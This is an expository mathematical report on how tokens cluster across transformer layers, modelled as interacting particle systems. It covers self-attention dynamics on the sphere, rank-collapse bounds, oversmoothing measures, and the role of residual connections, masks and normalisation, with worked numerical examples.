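# Transformers as interacting particle systems: token clustering across depth

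## Attention layers as moving particles: the model and the measures

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, as a list of vectors called tokens. The network passes the list through a stack of layers, and each layer moves every token to a new position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and today's large language models use it. Its distinctive component is attention, a step in which each token's movement depends on the positions of the others.

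This report examines whether tokens become more alike as they pass through the layers, and whether this can be proved. This matters in practice because if all the tokens became identical, every later layer would compute the same thing at every position, and the network could no longer tell one word of its input from another. The question also interests mathematicians because a set of points that all pull on one another is an interacting particle system. Long study of such systems, including flocking, opinion formation and coupled oscillators, has produced many theorems about when the points gather. Using this work requires a transformer simple enough to write as an equation.

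### What a transformer layer computes

The model starts with $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers that initially encodes a word and its position in the sequence. A layer then applies two operations to the list, which *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) describes for mathematicians roughly as follows.

The attention part uses three learned matrices. The query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ produce a score $\langle Qx_i, Kx_j\rangle$ for every pair of tokens, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The softmax function turns the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The value matrix $V$ determines what each token passes on. The result for token $i$ is a weighted average over all tokens:

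$$\text{Attention}(X)_i=\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics. At $\beta=0$ every weight equals $1/n$ and each token receives the plain average. As $\beta$ grows, the weight concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores. Engineers usually multiply the scores by $1/\sqrt d$ rather than set $\beta$ directly, so $\beta$ stands for the combined effect of that factor and the typical size of the query and key matrices.

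The layer adds the attention output to each token through a residual connection, giving the update $x_i \leftarrow x_i+\text{Attention}(X)_i$. The feed-forward layer, a small neural network that acts on each token separately, then applies $x_i\leftarrow x_i+W_2\,\sigma(W_1x_i+b_1)+b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Tokens interact only in the attention part. The network also applies normalisation around both parts, rescaling the tokens to control their length.

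### From layers to a differential equation

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) derives the theory's central model through three simplifications.

The model treats the layer number as time. Because of the residual connection, each layer adds a displacement to a token's old position to get its new one. Computers approximate the path of an object with known velocity in the same way. If each displacement is small, the stack of layers approximates a differential equation, with the displacement in the role of velocity. Researchers had earlier applied the same idea to residual networks, which process one vector at a time.

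The most common version of normalisation, root-mean-square normalisation, divides each token by its length and then multiplies its coordinates by trained factors. As a second simplification, Geshkovski and colleagues set all these factors to one, so that every token stays on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length one. In support they point to a trained language model, ALBERT XLarge v2, whose factors average 0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.008. Nearly equal factors only change the radius of the sphere. This evidence comes from a single model, and very unequal factors would put a network's tokens on an ellipsoid instead.

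Staying on the sphere changes the velocity. Suppose a token $x$ of length one takes a small step $h$ in the direction $a$ and the network then rescales it to length one. To first order in $h$ the new position is

$$\frac{x+ha}{\|x+ha\|}\approx x+h\,\bigl(a-\langle x,a\rangle x\bigr).$$

The rescaling removes the part of $a$ that points along $x$ and keeps the part tangent to the sphere. We write this projection as $\mathbf P_x^{\perp}a=a-\langle x,a\rangle x$.

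Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, show how tokens can diverge or shrink to the origin without normalisation to keep them on the sphere. They take a Gaussian cloud of infinitely many tokens centred at the origin, with $Q=K=I$ and $V=\varepsilon I$. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ then obeys $\dot\Sigma=2\varepsilon\Sigma^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the largest variance becomes infinite at the finite time $1/(2\varepsilon\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is its initial value. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the cloud shrinks to the origin.

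The last simplification is the most drastic: all three matrices become the identity. A token then attends most to the tokens nearest to it in direction, and each token passes on its own vector unchanged. What remains is the self-attention dynamics, or SA:

$$\dot x_i=\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}\Bigl(\frac1{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\Bigr),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}.\tag{SA}$$

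In words, each token moves along the sphere toward a softmax-weighted average of all the tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues also study a companion model, the unnormalised self-attention dynamics, or USA:

$$\dot x_i=\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\Bigr).\tag{USA}$$

"Unnormalised" refers only to the softmax denominator $Z_i$. USA replaces $Z_i$ by $n$ but keeps the projection, so its tokens also stay on the sphere. The prose of Rigollet's survey describes USA as omitting the projection too, but the formula there retains it. Since $Z_i$ is positive, a token in any given configuration moves in the same direction under both models. Only its speed differs, by a factor $Z_i/n$ between $e^{-\beta}$ and $e^{\beta}$. This factor varies from token to token, so the two models can trace different paths over time.

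The attraction of USA is that it climbs a hill. Define the interaction energy, with $i$ and $j$ each running over all $n$ tokens, as

$$E_\beta=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{2\beta},$$

which grows as tokens align and reaches its maximum when they all coincide. Under USA the tokens always move in the direction that increases this energy fastest, which makes USA a gradient flow and opens it to a large set of standard tools. SA also increases the energy at every moment, but it is a gradient flow only if one measures distances in an altered way that depends on the $Z_i$.

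### Three tokens on a circle

For example, suppose $\beta=1$ and three tokens A, B and C lie on the unit circle at angles of 0°, 60° and 150°. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so A has scores of 1 with itself, 0.5 with B and −0.866 with C. The exponentials of these scores are 2.718, 1.649 and 0.421, which sum to 4.788. Dividing each by the sum gives A weights of 0.57 on itself, 0.34 on B and 0.09 on C.

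With these weights, the average of the three vectors is (0.664, 0.342). Adding it to A at (1, 0) gives (1.664, 0.342), and rescaling to length one moves A to 11.6°. Updating the other two tokens in the same way, still using the old positions of all three, completes one attention step. The last column repeats the calculation with $\beta=5$.

| Token | Angle before | Weights on A, B, C at β = 1 | Angle after, β = 1 | Angle after, β = 5 |
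|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.57, 0.34, 0.09 | 11.6° | 1.9° |
| B | 60° | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 57.3° | 58.3° |
| C | 150° | 0.10, 0.24, 0.66 | 139.4° | 149.8° |

At $\beta=1$ the arc that holds all three tokens has shrunk from 150° to about 128°. It will keep shrinking, because each new position is a positive combination of the old ones and so lies between the outermost two. At $\beta=5$, A and B move almost 4° closer together while C moves by a fifth of a degree, since A's attention weight on C is now less than 0.01%. Nearby tokens gather first and distant ones hardly interact, so large values of $\beta$ produce several clusters that can last a long time.

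The step in the table covers a full layer. SA is the limit of many tiny steps of the same kind, and its initial velocities have the same directions as the movements in the table. A moves forward at 0.34 radians per unit of time, B moves back at 0.08 and C moves back at 0.29. Under USA the three speeds are 0.55, 0.14 and 0.40.

### From a list of tokens to a distribution

Neither SA nor USA depends on the order of the list. If one shuffles the input tokens, the output is the same set of vectors, shuffled in the same way, and any information about word order has to sit inside the vectors themselves. One can therefore replace the list by a distribution $\mu_t$ that places mass $1/n$ at the position of each token at time $t$. The velocity at a point $x$ depends on the token at $x$ and on the whole distribution; call it $v[\mu_t](x)$. The distribution then obeys the continuity equation

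$$\partial_t\mu_t+\operatorname{div}\bigl(\mu_t\,v[\mu_t]\bigr)=0,$$

which expresses that mass moves with the velocity $v$ and that none appears or disappears. The same equation governs a river carrying dye, except that here the dye determines the current.

The equation also makes sense for a smooth distribution with no individual tokens. This is the mean-field limit, which describes very many tokens at once. A classical argument due to Dobrushin justifies passing to this limit. If $\mu^n$ starts as $n$ tokens and $\mu$ starts as a smooth distribution close to them, the distance between the two at time $t$ is at most $e^{Ct}$ times their starting distance, for some constant $C$. (Distance here means how far, on average, mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.) Geshkovski and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this bound. It grows exponentially with time, and the questions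 of interest concern long times. The starting distance also shrinks slowly as tokens are added, only like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ for $n$ tokens drawn at random. In dimension 11, halving it takes about a thousand times as many tokens, and language models work in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A theorem about the smooth limit therefore does not automatically apply to a prompt of a few thousand tokens, and the two settings need separate proofs.

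### Where the particle view comes from

The idea began as a way to design better networks. In *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) observed that a transformer has the same form as a standard numerical scheme for moving particles, with tokens as particles and layers as time steps. They matched attention to the interaction between particles, which they call diffusion (though the particles need not spread out), and the feed-forward layer to each particle's own motion, which they call convection. A more accurate scheme for the same equation puts half a step of individual motion before the interaction and half a step after it. They built a network on this pattern that outperformed ordinary transformers of the same size in their tests, but they did not study where the particles end up.

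*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) treats attention as a map from one probability distribution to another, so that a network with $H$ layers runs a deterministic particle system for $H$ steps. It also gives an early result for infinite depth. If the layers share their weights and each layer brings any two distributions closer by a fixed factor, the tokens approach a limit that is the same for every input. The condition is demanding, and Vuckovic et al. call the conclusion quite strong.

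*Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the continuous-time equation without normalisation, keeping the residual connection, omitting the feed-forward layer and using the same weights in every layer. Under a symmetry condition on the matrices, Sander and colleagues proved that attention with the softmax denominator is not a gradient flow in the usual geometry of distributions, and that removing the denominator makes it one. USA is the equation without the denominator, on the sphere. They also found that the relative signs of the query, key and value matrices determine whether tokens aggregate or spread, so attention alone does not guarantee that tokens gather.

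### What the model omits

SA differs considerably from a working language model. Real transformers divide attention among several heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and combine the results. They also have feed-forward layers, which Geshkovski and colleagues describe as critically important in applications and beyond the reach of their methods. Their weights vary between layers, as *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out, whereas SA applies the same rule at all times. ALBERT is an exception because it uses the same weights in every layer.

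Models that generate text also use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In SA, every token attends to every other. If SA had a mask and identity matrices, the first token would attend only to itself and never move.

Of the features the model leaves out, finite depth affects the theorems most directly. Most of them describe what happens as time goes to infinity, but transformers usually have between 10 and 100 attention layers, according to Castin and colleagues. The number of layers does not translate directly into model time, because the time a layer represents depends on how far it moves the tokens. Determining whether tokens meet before the last layer therefore requires convergence rates as well as a proof that they eventually meet. Using continuous time seems harmless for this model, since Geshkovski and colleagues report that the same techniques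 yield their results in discrete time.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Castin and colleagues proved that the mean-field description remains valid with several heads, masking and weights that vary over time, for tokens that start in a bounded region and networks without normalisation or feed-forward layers. Their result does not establish whether the tokens cluster. The support for using identity matrices is numerical. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, clustering looked much the same when they drew the three matrices at random.

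### Measuring whether tokens are alike

A cluster is a group of tokens whose vectors nearly coincide in direction. In the single-cluster state, also called consensus or synchronisation, all tokens coincide. "Oversmoothing" is a looser term for tokens becoming more alike with depth. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show that researchers have measured it in three different ways. $X$ denotes the matrix whose rows are the tokens.

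The mean pairwise cosine similarity averages the cosine of the angle over all pairs of tokens:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

It equals 1 when all tokens point the same way. In the worked example with $\beta=1$, it rises from −0.12 to 0.07 in one step.

The distance from the mean token is the norm of $X$ after subtracting the average token $\bar x$ from every row, divided by the norm of the matrix whose rows all equal $\bar x$. It is 0 only when all tokens have the same length and direction.

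Effective rank concerns the number of directions that the tokens occupy. The ordinary rank of $X$ counts its nonzero singular values, which measure how far the tokens extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. That count is fragile, since a tiny singular value adds as much to it as a large one. Effective rank divides the singular values by their sum to obtain proportions $p_1,\dots,p_r$ and takes the exponential of their entropy:

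$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i\Bigr).$$

Two unit vectors 10° apart have rank 2 but effective rank 1.32. Rank collapse means that $X$ approaches a rank-one matrix, whose tokens all lie along a single line, and its effective rank approaches 1.

If the distance from the mean token goes to zero, the mean cosine goes to 1, and if the mean cosine goes to 1, the effective rank goes to 1. Neither converse holds, and four tokens are enough to construct a counterexample to each.

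| Four tokens | Mean pairwise cosine | Distance from mean token | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same direction, lengths 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two at $u$, two at $-u$ | −0.33 | undefined (the mean is zero) | 1 |
| Two at $u$, two at right angles to $u$ | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The third row matters most because it shows that a proof or measurement of rank collapse is not evidence that the tokens have become the same. Its two opposite clusters have collapsed to rank one as completely as four identical tokens, yet the network can still distinguish the groups, and the mean cosine is negative. On the unit sphere, the third row can occur but the second cannot, because all tokens have equal length.

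The fourth row shows that a mean cosine can hide clusters. Its tokens form two perfect clusters, but their mean cosine of 0.33 is the same as that of four unclustered tokens with a cosine of 0.33 between every pair. For this reason, Geshkovski and colleagues plot the whole histogram of pairwise cosines when they look for clusters in ALBERT. A peak near 1 with a second peak lower down indicates several groups, while a single peak that drifts toward 1 indicates that all the tokens are converging.

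## Stacked attention layers: when tokens become identical and when they do not

SA treats depth as continuous time. Other theorems keep the layers discrete and describe the token matrix $X$ after $L$ layers. In some of these theorems all tokens become identical within a few layers, and in others they never do. The results are compatible because they concern different architectures, and the residual connection accounts for most of the difference.

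### Attention with nothing else

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a network that consists of attention layers only, with no residual connections, feed-forward layers or normalisation. Each layer has $m$ heads. Head $h$ has an attention matrix $P_h$, whose entries are positive and whose rows each sum to one, and a weight matrix $W_h$, which combines the value matrix with a learned output matrix. Apart from an offset that is the same for every token, the layer computes

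$$X'=\sum_{h=1}^{m}P_hXW_h.$$

Multiplication by $P_h$ from the left mixes the tokens, while multiplication by $W_h$ from the right changes every token by the same rule. Substituting each layer into the next gives the path decomposition:

$$X^L=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L}\bigl(P^L_{h_L}\cdots P^1_{h_1}\bigr)\,X\,\bigl(W^1_{h_1}\cdots W^L_{h_L}\bigr).$$

A path consists of one head from each layer. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the language model BERT, there are nearly nine trillion paths. On every path, the left-hand factor is a product of averaging matrices. Repeated averaging brings the rows of a matrix together, so each term of the sum approaches a matrix with identical rows, and the sum of such matrices also has identical rows.

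To measure how far the tokens are from identical, Dong and colleagues subtract from $X$ the nearest matrix with identical rows. They call the remainder, $\text{res}(X)$, the residual, but it is unrelated to the residual connection, so "deviation" is a safer word. They measure the size of $\text{res}(X)$ by $\|\cdot\|_{1,\infty}$, the square root of the product of the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum.

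The bound also needs a limit on the weights. Let $\kappa$ be at least as large as $\|W_{QK}\|_1\|W_h\|_{1,\infty}$ for every head in every layer, where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the query and key matrices. (The paper writes $\beta$ for this number, which is not the inverse temperature.) If query and key vectors have $d_{qk}$ coordinates, then

$$\|\text{res}(X^L)\|_{1,\infty}\le\left(\frac{4\kappa m}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\|\text{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^{\,3^L}.$$

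The powers of three come from a bound on a single layer, $\|\text{res}(X')\|\le c\,\|\text{res}(X)\|^3$ with $c=4\kappa m/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores does not change its softmax weights, so such constants can be dropped. The remaining scores have one part that is the same for every token and one that is quadratic in the deviation $\text{res}(X)$. If the quadratic part were zero, all tokens would use the same attention weights, receive the same average, and coincide after one layer. Otherwise, the weights differ between tokens by an amount quadratic in the deviation. Because these weights are applied to the deviations themselves, the remaining difference between tokens is cubic.

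With identity matrices, attention leaves the mean of two tokens of length one unchanged and multiplies their difference by $\tanh\bigl(\beta(1-\cos\theta)/2\bigr)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For small angles, this factor is about $\beta\theta^2/4$, so the new angle is roughly proportional to $\theta^3$. At $\beta=1$, with the tokens rescaled to length one after each layer, an angle of 40° shrinks to 4.9° after one layer and 0.009° after two.

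The general bound is simpler when the deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt c$, because the scaled deviation after each layer is then at most the cube of its previous value. If it starts at 0.5, it is at most about 0.125, 0.002 and $7\times10^{-9}$ after one, two and three layers. This decay is called "doubly exponential" because the exponent grows as $3^L$ over $L$ layers, rather than in proportion to $L$ as in ordinary exponential decay.

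The theorem guarantees convergence only when the scaled deviation is below 1. At 1.1, the successive bounds are 1.33, 2.36 and 13. Dong and colleagues state the guarantee as $c<1$ for inputs with a small deviation. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a deviation of 4 gives a scaled value of 2 even when $c=0.25$. The norm also grows with the size of the input. For 128 tokens with 768 coordinates, a deviation whose entries all have size 0.01 has a norm of about 3.1. One step of the proof also replaces $e^x$ by $1+2x$, which is an upper bound for positive $x$ only up to about 1.26. The theorem thus describes the last stage of a collapse, when the tokens are already close, although Dong and colleagues saw convergence far outside this range in their experiments.

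### Adding residual connections

With residual connections, a path can also skip layers. There are then $\binom{L}{l}m^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. The single path with $l=0$ skips every layer and leaves the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this path to prove that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the deviation never falls below its starting value, however deep the network.

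This is a weak statement. The paper's simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. The example proves that collapse is not inevitable, but it does not show how a network with working attention behaves. The paper leaves a sharp lower bound as an open problem.

Their 2021 measurements go further than this theorem. They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, with both random and trained weights. At each layer they divided the size of the deviation by the size of the whole token matrix. The networks with residual connections avoided the collapse. Without these connections, the ratio fell rapidly toward zero in all three models, and the feed-forward layers did not seem to help.

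Dong and colleagues warn against taking that last observation as a description of trained transformers. The feed-forward layers had been trained with residual connections in place, and removing those connections drastically changed the layers' inputs. Dong and colleagues expected a retrained network to collapse more slowly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that residual connections matter in these models than it is for any conclusion about feed-forward layers.

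Dong and colleagues avoided the mismatch in a smaller experiment by training without residual connections from the start. They trained a single layer to move two points in the plane along opposite arcs of a circle, giving it the correct current positions at every training step. They then applied the layer repeatedly to its own output. With attention alone, the two points merged instead of following their arcs. The merging slowed as the hidden dimension rose from 32 to 128, and at 128 it was hardly visible. This agrees with the bound, since wider layers start with a larger $\kappa$. Adding a feed-forward layer or a residual connection stopped the merging or slowed it drastically.

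Dong and colleagues also tested which paths carry useful information. They trained six-layer networks with two or three heads per layer on three small tasks, then computed predictions using only paths of one length at a time. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 in memorising random labels, 0.6 in sorting letters and 0.65 in finding which points lie on a convex hull. Long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

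The theorem supports this conclusion only indirectly. The attention matrices along a path depend on the complete token vectors at each layer, including what the other paths contribute. Cubic convergence occurs only if those vectors are already nearly alike. If the residual connection keeps them different, a long path loses information only at the slower rate of repeated averaging.

### The eigenvalue that decides

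Dovonon and colleagues obtained a sharper criterion by simplifying in another direction. They keep the residual connection but use the same attention matrix $A$ and the same weights in every layer. If $W$ is the value matrix times the output matrix, the update is $X_\ell=X_{\ell-1}+AX_{\ell-1}W$. Stacking the columns of $X$ into one long vector turns this into multiplication by a single matrix:

$$\text{vec}(X_\ell)=(I+H\otimes A)\,\text{vec}(X_{\ell-1}),\qquad H=W^\top.$$

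The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $H$ with that entry times a copy of $A$. The update has an eigenvalue $1+\lambda^H\lambda^A$ for each eigenvalue $\lambda^H$ of $H$ and $\lambda^A$ of $A$. After $\ell$ layers, each eigenvalue of the update is raised to the power $\ell$, so the one with the largest absolute value eventually outweighs the rest.

The entries of $A$ are positive and each row sums to 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 1. The matching eigenvector has all entries equal, which corresponds to giving every token the same vector. The other eigenvalues have absolute values below 1 and correspond to differences between tokens. Whether tokens align depends on which of these patterns grows fastest.

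Suppose there are two tokens with one coordinate each, and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2. The first belongs to the mean of the tokens and the second to their difference. If $H$ is the number 0.5, each layer multiplies the mean by $1+0.5\times1=1.5$ and the difference by $1+0.5\times0.2=1.1$. If $H=-0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9.

| Update | Mean, per layer | Difference, per layer | Difference relative to mean after 12 layers (start = 1) |
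|---|---|---|---|
| $H=0.5$, residual connection | × 1.5 | × 1.1 | 0.024 |
| $H=-0.5$, residual connection | × 0.5 | × 0.9 | about 1,160 |
| $H=0.5$, no residual connection | × 0.5 | × 0.1 | $4\times10^{-9}$ |

With $H=0.5$, tokens that start at 1.5 and 0.5 reach 131.3 and 128.2 after 12 layers. The gap between them grows from 1 to about 3.1, but they become nearly equal relative to their size. With $H=-0.5$, they end at 0.1415 and −0.1410, pointing in opposite directions.

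The general theorem has the same structure. If the dominating eigenvalue comes from $\lambda^A=1$, all tokens approach the same vector, and all three measures of oversmoothing reach their limits. If it comes from the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ instead, the rank collapses because the tokens approach a single line, but they neither coincide nor all point the same way. When several eigenvalues tie for the largest absolute value, the rank can stay above one. Dovonon and colleagues also give a condition on $H$ alone: positive eigenvalues lead to alignment, and eigenvalues in $[-1,0)$ prevent it.

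Without the residual connection, the eigenvalues are $\lambda^H\lambda^A$. The pattern with $\lambda^A=1$ always dominates, whatever the sign of $H$, which agrees with Dong and colleagues. Convergence is only exponential because a fixed $A$ cannot become more uniform as the tokens approach each other.

The proof has a gap in the general case because it treats the eigenvalues of $A$ as real, which does not follow from $A$ having positive entries. They are real if the score of token $i$ for token $j$ always equals the score of $j$ for $i$, as in SA, but learned query and key matrices need not produce symmetric scores.

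### Vision transformers and a small BERT

Dovonon and colleagues applied the three measures to trained networks and found different trends. In four vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, tokens became more similar with depth. Effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models but kept dropping in the deeper ones. In a small vision transformer trained on the CIFAR-100 image set, tokens became less similar with depth by all three measures. In a BERT model trained for at most a day on The Pile, a large text collection, similarity rose and fell from layer to layer.

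The researchers also report the effect of each component separately for seven unmodified models. Attention raised the mean cosine similarity in all seven, by 0.04 in the CIFAR-100 model and by 0.26 in the BERT model. Normalisation lowered it in five and hardly changed it in the other two. Feed-forward layers could raise or lower it. Rescaling a vector to length one cannot change its angle with any other vector, so the effect of normalisation must come from the parts of layer normalisation that SA omits, namely subtracting the average of a token's coordinates and applying the trained factors and offsets.

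Another experiment tested the condition on $H$ by training networks whose $H$ had eigenvalues of only one sign. On CIFAR-100, the results matched the theory on all three measures. On ImageNet, the sign had little effect except on effective rank in later layers. In the BERT model, negative eigenvalues somewhat reduced cosine similarity but barely affected the other two measures.

Dovonon and colleagues suggest that the trained factors of the normalisation explain part of the discrepancy. With normalisation at the input of the attention block (Pre-LN), a negative factor reverses the sign of what the block adds to a token. The typical eigenvalue of $H$ also doesn't predict a network's behaviour. In the trained vision models the eigenvalues tend to be negative, yet most of the models made their tokens more similar. In the theorem, one eigenvalue out of hundreds can dominate the result, and the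 full network also has feed-forward layers, normalisation and weights that differ from layer to layer. Dovonon and colleagues could not extend the eigenvalue calculation to feed-forward layers or normalisation without further assumptions.

### Masks slow the mixing

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, returned to networks without residual connections, but let the attention matrices change from layer to layer and restricted which tokens may attend to which. They treat such a mask as a directed graph in which an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ means that $i$ can attend to $j$. Collapse requires one token from which arrows lead to every other token, directly or through intermediate ones. Let $r$ be the number of steps from the best-placed such token to the token farthest from it. If the weight matrices satisfy certain bounds,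 then every permitted attention weight is at least some $\varepsilon>0$, and the distance $\mu$ of the tokens from their mean obeys

$$\mu(X^{(t)})\le C\,(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

after $t$ layers. This rate is only exponential, but unlike the cubing bound it holds from any starting position.

Under a causal mask, every token can attend to the first one, so $r=1$, as with full attention. If each of 128 tokens can attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours, $r=64$ and the bound falls far more slowly.

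An upper bound alone cannot prove that collapse is slow, since the tokens might converge much faster than the bound requires. For the narrow window, a direct argument shows that it is slow. Information travels one position per layer, so the first and last of 128 tokens depend on entirely separate parts of the input until layer 64. Before then, they can coincide only by chance. For the same reason, a network that needs to combine distant words must have enough layers to connect them.

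Wu and colleagues ran BERT's attention layers alone on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. They found that $\mu$ fell exponentially under all four masks they tried, and more slowly under the more local ones. Sharper attention (a larger inverse temperature) also slowed the fall, especially under full attention and in the early layers. Because $\mu$ is an absolute distance, it also falls when all token vectors shrink. Without normalisation, part of the decline may therefore reflect shorter vectors instead of smaller angles.

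### Normalisation can hold tokens apart

Wu and colleagues point out that normalisation rescales each token by its own factor, so it should multiply the token matrix from the left, which changes how the tokens mix. Dong and colleagues had put it on the right, where the weights can absorb it, and argued that normalisation plays no role in rank collapse.

The correction does not by itself stop tokens from becoming identical. Wu and colleagues prove that if every value matrix is orthogonal, so that it only rotates or reflects, normalised tokens still converge exponentially to one point. The theorem assumes that every token can reach every other through the mask and that the initial tokens are linearly independent. A causal mask fails the first condition, so they give a second result for that case, which requires every pair of initial tokens to have a non-negative cosine. The initial embeddings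 in BERT and ALBERT met this requirement in the excerpts they checked.

Other value matrices allow a different outcome, and two tokens in the plane are enough to show it. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself. Let the second attend equally to both, and let the value matrix be a shear:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

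The tokens are rows, so $W_V$ sends $(a,b)$ to $(a,\,2a+b)$. If the first token starts with $a>0$, its slope $b/a$ increases by 2 in every layer and it approaches $(0,1)$. Suppose the first token is at $(0,1)$ and the second is at $(-0.5,-0.866)$. The shear moves the second token to $(-0.5,-1.866)$, averaging with the first token gives $(-0.25,-0.433)$, and rescaling to length one returns it to its starting point. The two tokens therefore stay 150° apart in every later layer.

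The rescaling factor is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second. With these factors, the rows of $A$ become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the second row no longer sums to one. The second token's update is therefore no longer an average, so the argument that repeated averaging makes rows identical does not apply. Once the first token has settled, the second approaches this position from anywhere on a 150° arc, so the example does not depend on a perfectly chosen start.

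Wu and colleagues extend the construction to more tokens and dimensions. With a causal mask and some choice of weights, the network has resting states of every rank from one to the maximum, with at least $2^k$ for each rank $k$. The inputs that avoid collapse to rank one also have positive measure, so a random input has a positive chance of avoiding it.

The result is limited to specially constructed weights and layers without a residual connection. The convergence analysis for each token assumes that earlier tokens have already settled. In simulations, the high-rank states attracted tokens only from relatively small regions. The construction also relies on the one-way structure of the causal mask, and it remained open whether full attention allows anything similar.

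Their experiments at least agree that normalisation matters. Adding it to attention layers with random weights kept $\mu$ well above zero, even with 128 layers. In the trained BERT, normalisation, the residual connections and other components together helped to stabilise the tokens.

Wu and colleagues also examined complete pretrained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token matrices kept full rank, with their smallest singular values well above zero, while the average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth. Because this measure ignores the cosine's sign, the rise shows that tokens gather near a line, but not whether they form one cluster or two opposite ones.

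A full-rank matrix can still have a very low effective rank. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, measured an effective rank of about 3 to 4 at layer 8 of the smallest pretrained GPT-2. The measurement used only a small set of sentences, but it fits the observation by Wu and colleagues that one singular value usually dominates the others.

### What fixed attention leaves out

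Theorems on discrete layers can settle whether collapse is inevitable, and they identify the weights that cause or prevent it, but they are much less informative about how many layers it takes. The bound for masked attention holds for changing attention matrices only because it replaces each weight with the smallest possible one. For 128 tokens of length at most one, with full attention, identity query and key matrices and $\beta=5$, the guaranteed minimum weight is about $4\times10^{-7}$, so the bound needs almost three million layers to shrink by a factor of $e$.

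The eigenvalue theorem makes the mechanism clearer but holds $A$ fixed, whereas a transformer recomputes it from the tokens in every layer. For two tokens of length one with identity query and key matrices, the second eigenvalue of $A$ is the factor $\tanh\bigl(\beta(1-\cos\theta)/2\bigr)$ from the cubing example. At $\beta=1$, it is 0.2, as in the worked example, when the tokens are about 54° apart, and it falls toward zero as they move closer. With $H=0.5$, the factor for their difference then drops from 1.1 toward 1 while the factor for the mean stays at 1.5, so alignment speeds up.

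At a larger inverse temperature, the same feedback can nearly stop tokens from merging. Two tokens at right angles with $\beta=5$ give a second eigenvalue of 0.987, so each layer multiplies their mean by 1.5 and their difference by 1.493. Twelve layers at these factors would leave the difference at 95% of its original size relative to the mean. Nearby tokens still merge quickly, so which tokens form a group depends on where they start. With fixed attention, groups exist only if $A$ already contains them.

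## Theorems that all tokens end at one point on the sphere

The eigenvalues of a fixed attention matrix cannot determine where the tokens of SA go. The interaction energy can, because it rises for as long as any token moves. The central theorem covers both SA and USA with identity matrices, for any number of tokens $n\ge2$, any dimension $d\ge3$ and any inverse temperature $\beta\ge0$. From almost every starting position, all tokens converge to a single point $x^*$ on the sphere:

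$$\lim_{t\to\infty}x_i(t)=x^*\quad\text{for every }i.$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all starting positions, so randomly drawn tokens avoid them with probability one. Two tokens at exactly opposite points are one exception. Each pulls the other directly toward the centre of the sphere, and the projection removes this pull, so neither moves.

The theorem comes from control theory and is slightly older than the transformer. Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016), in *Almost global consensus on the n-sphere*, asked when agents moving on a sphere will converge to a single point. They note that, for topological reasons, no continuous rule of motion can bring the agents together from every starting arrangement.

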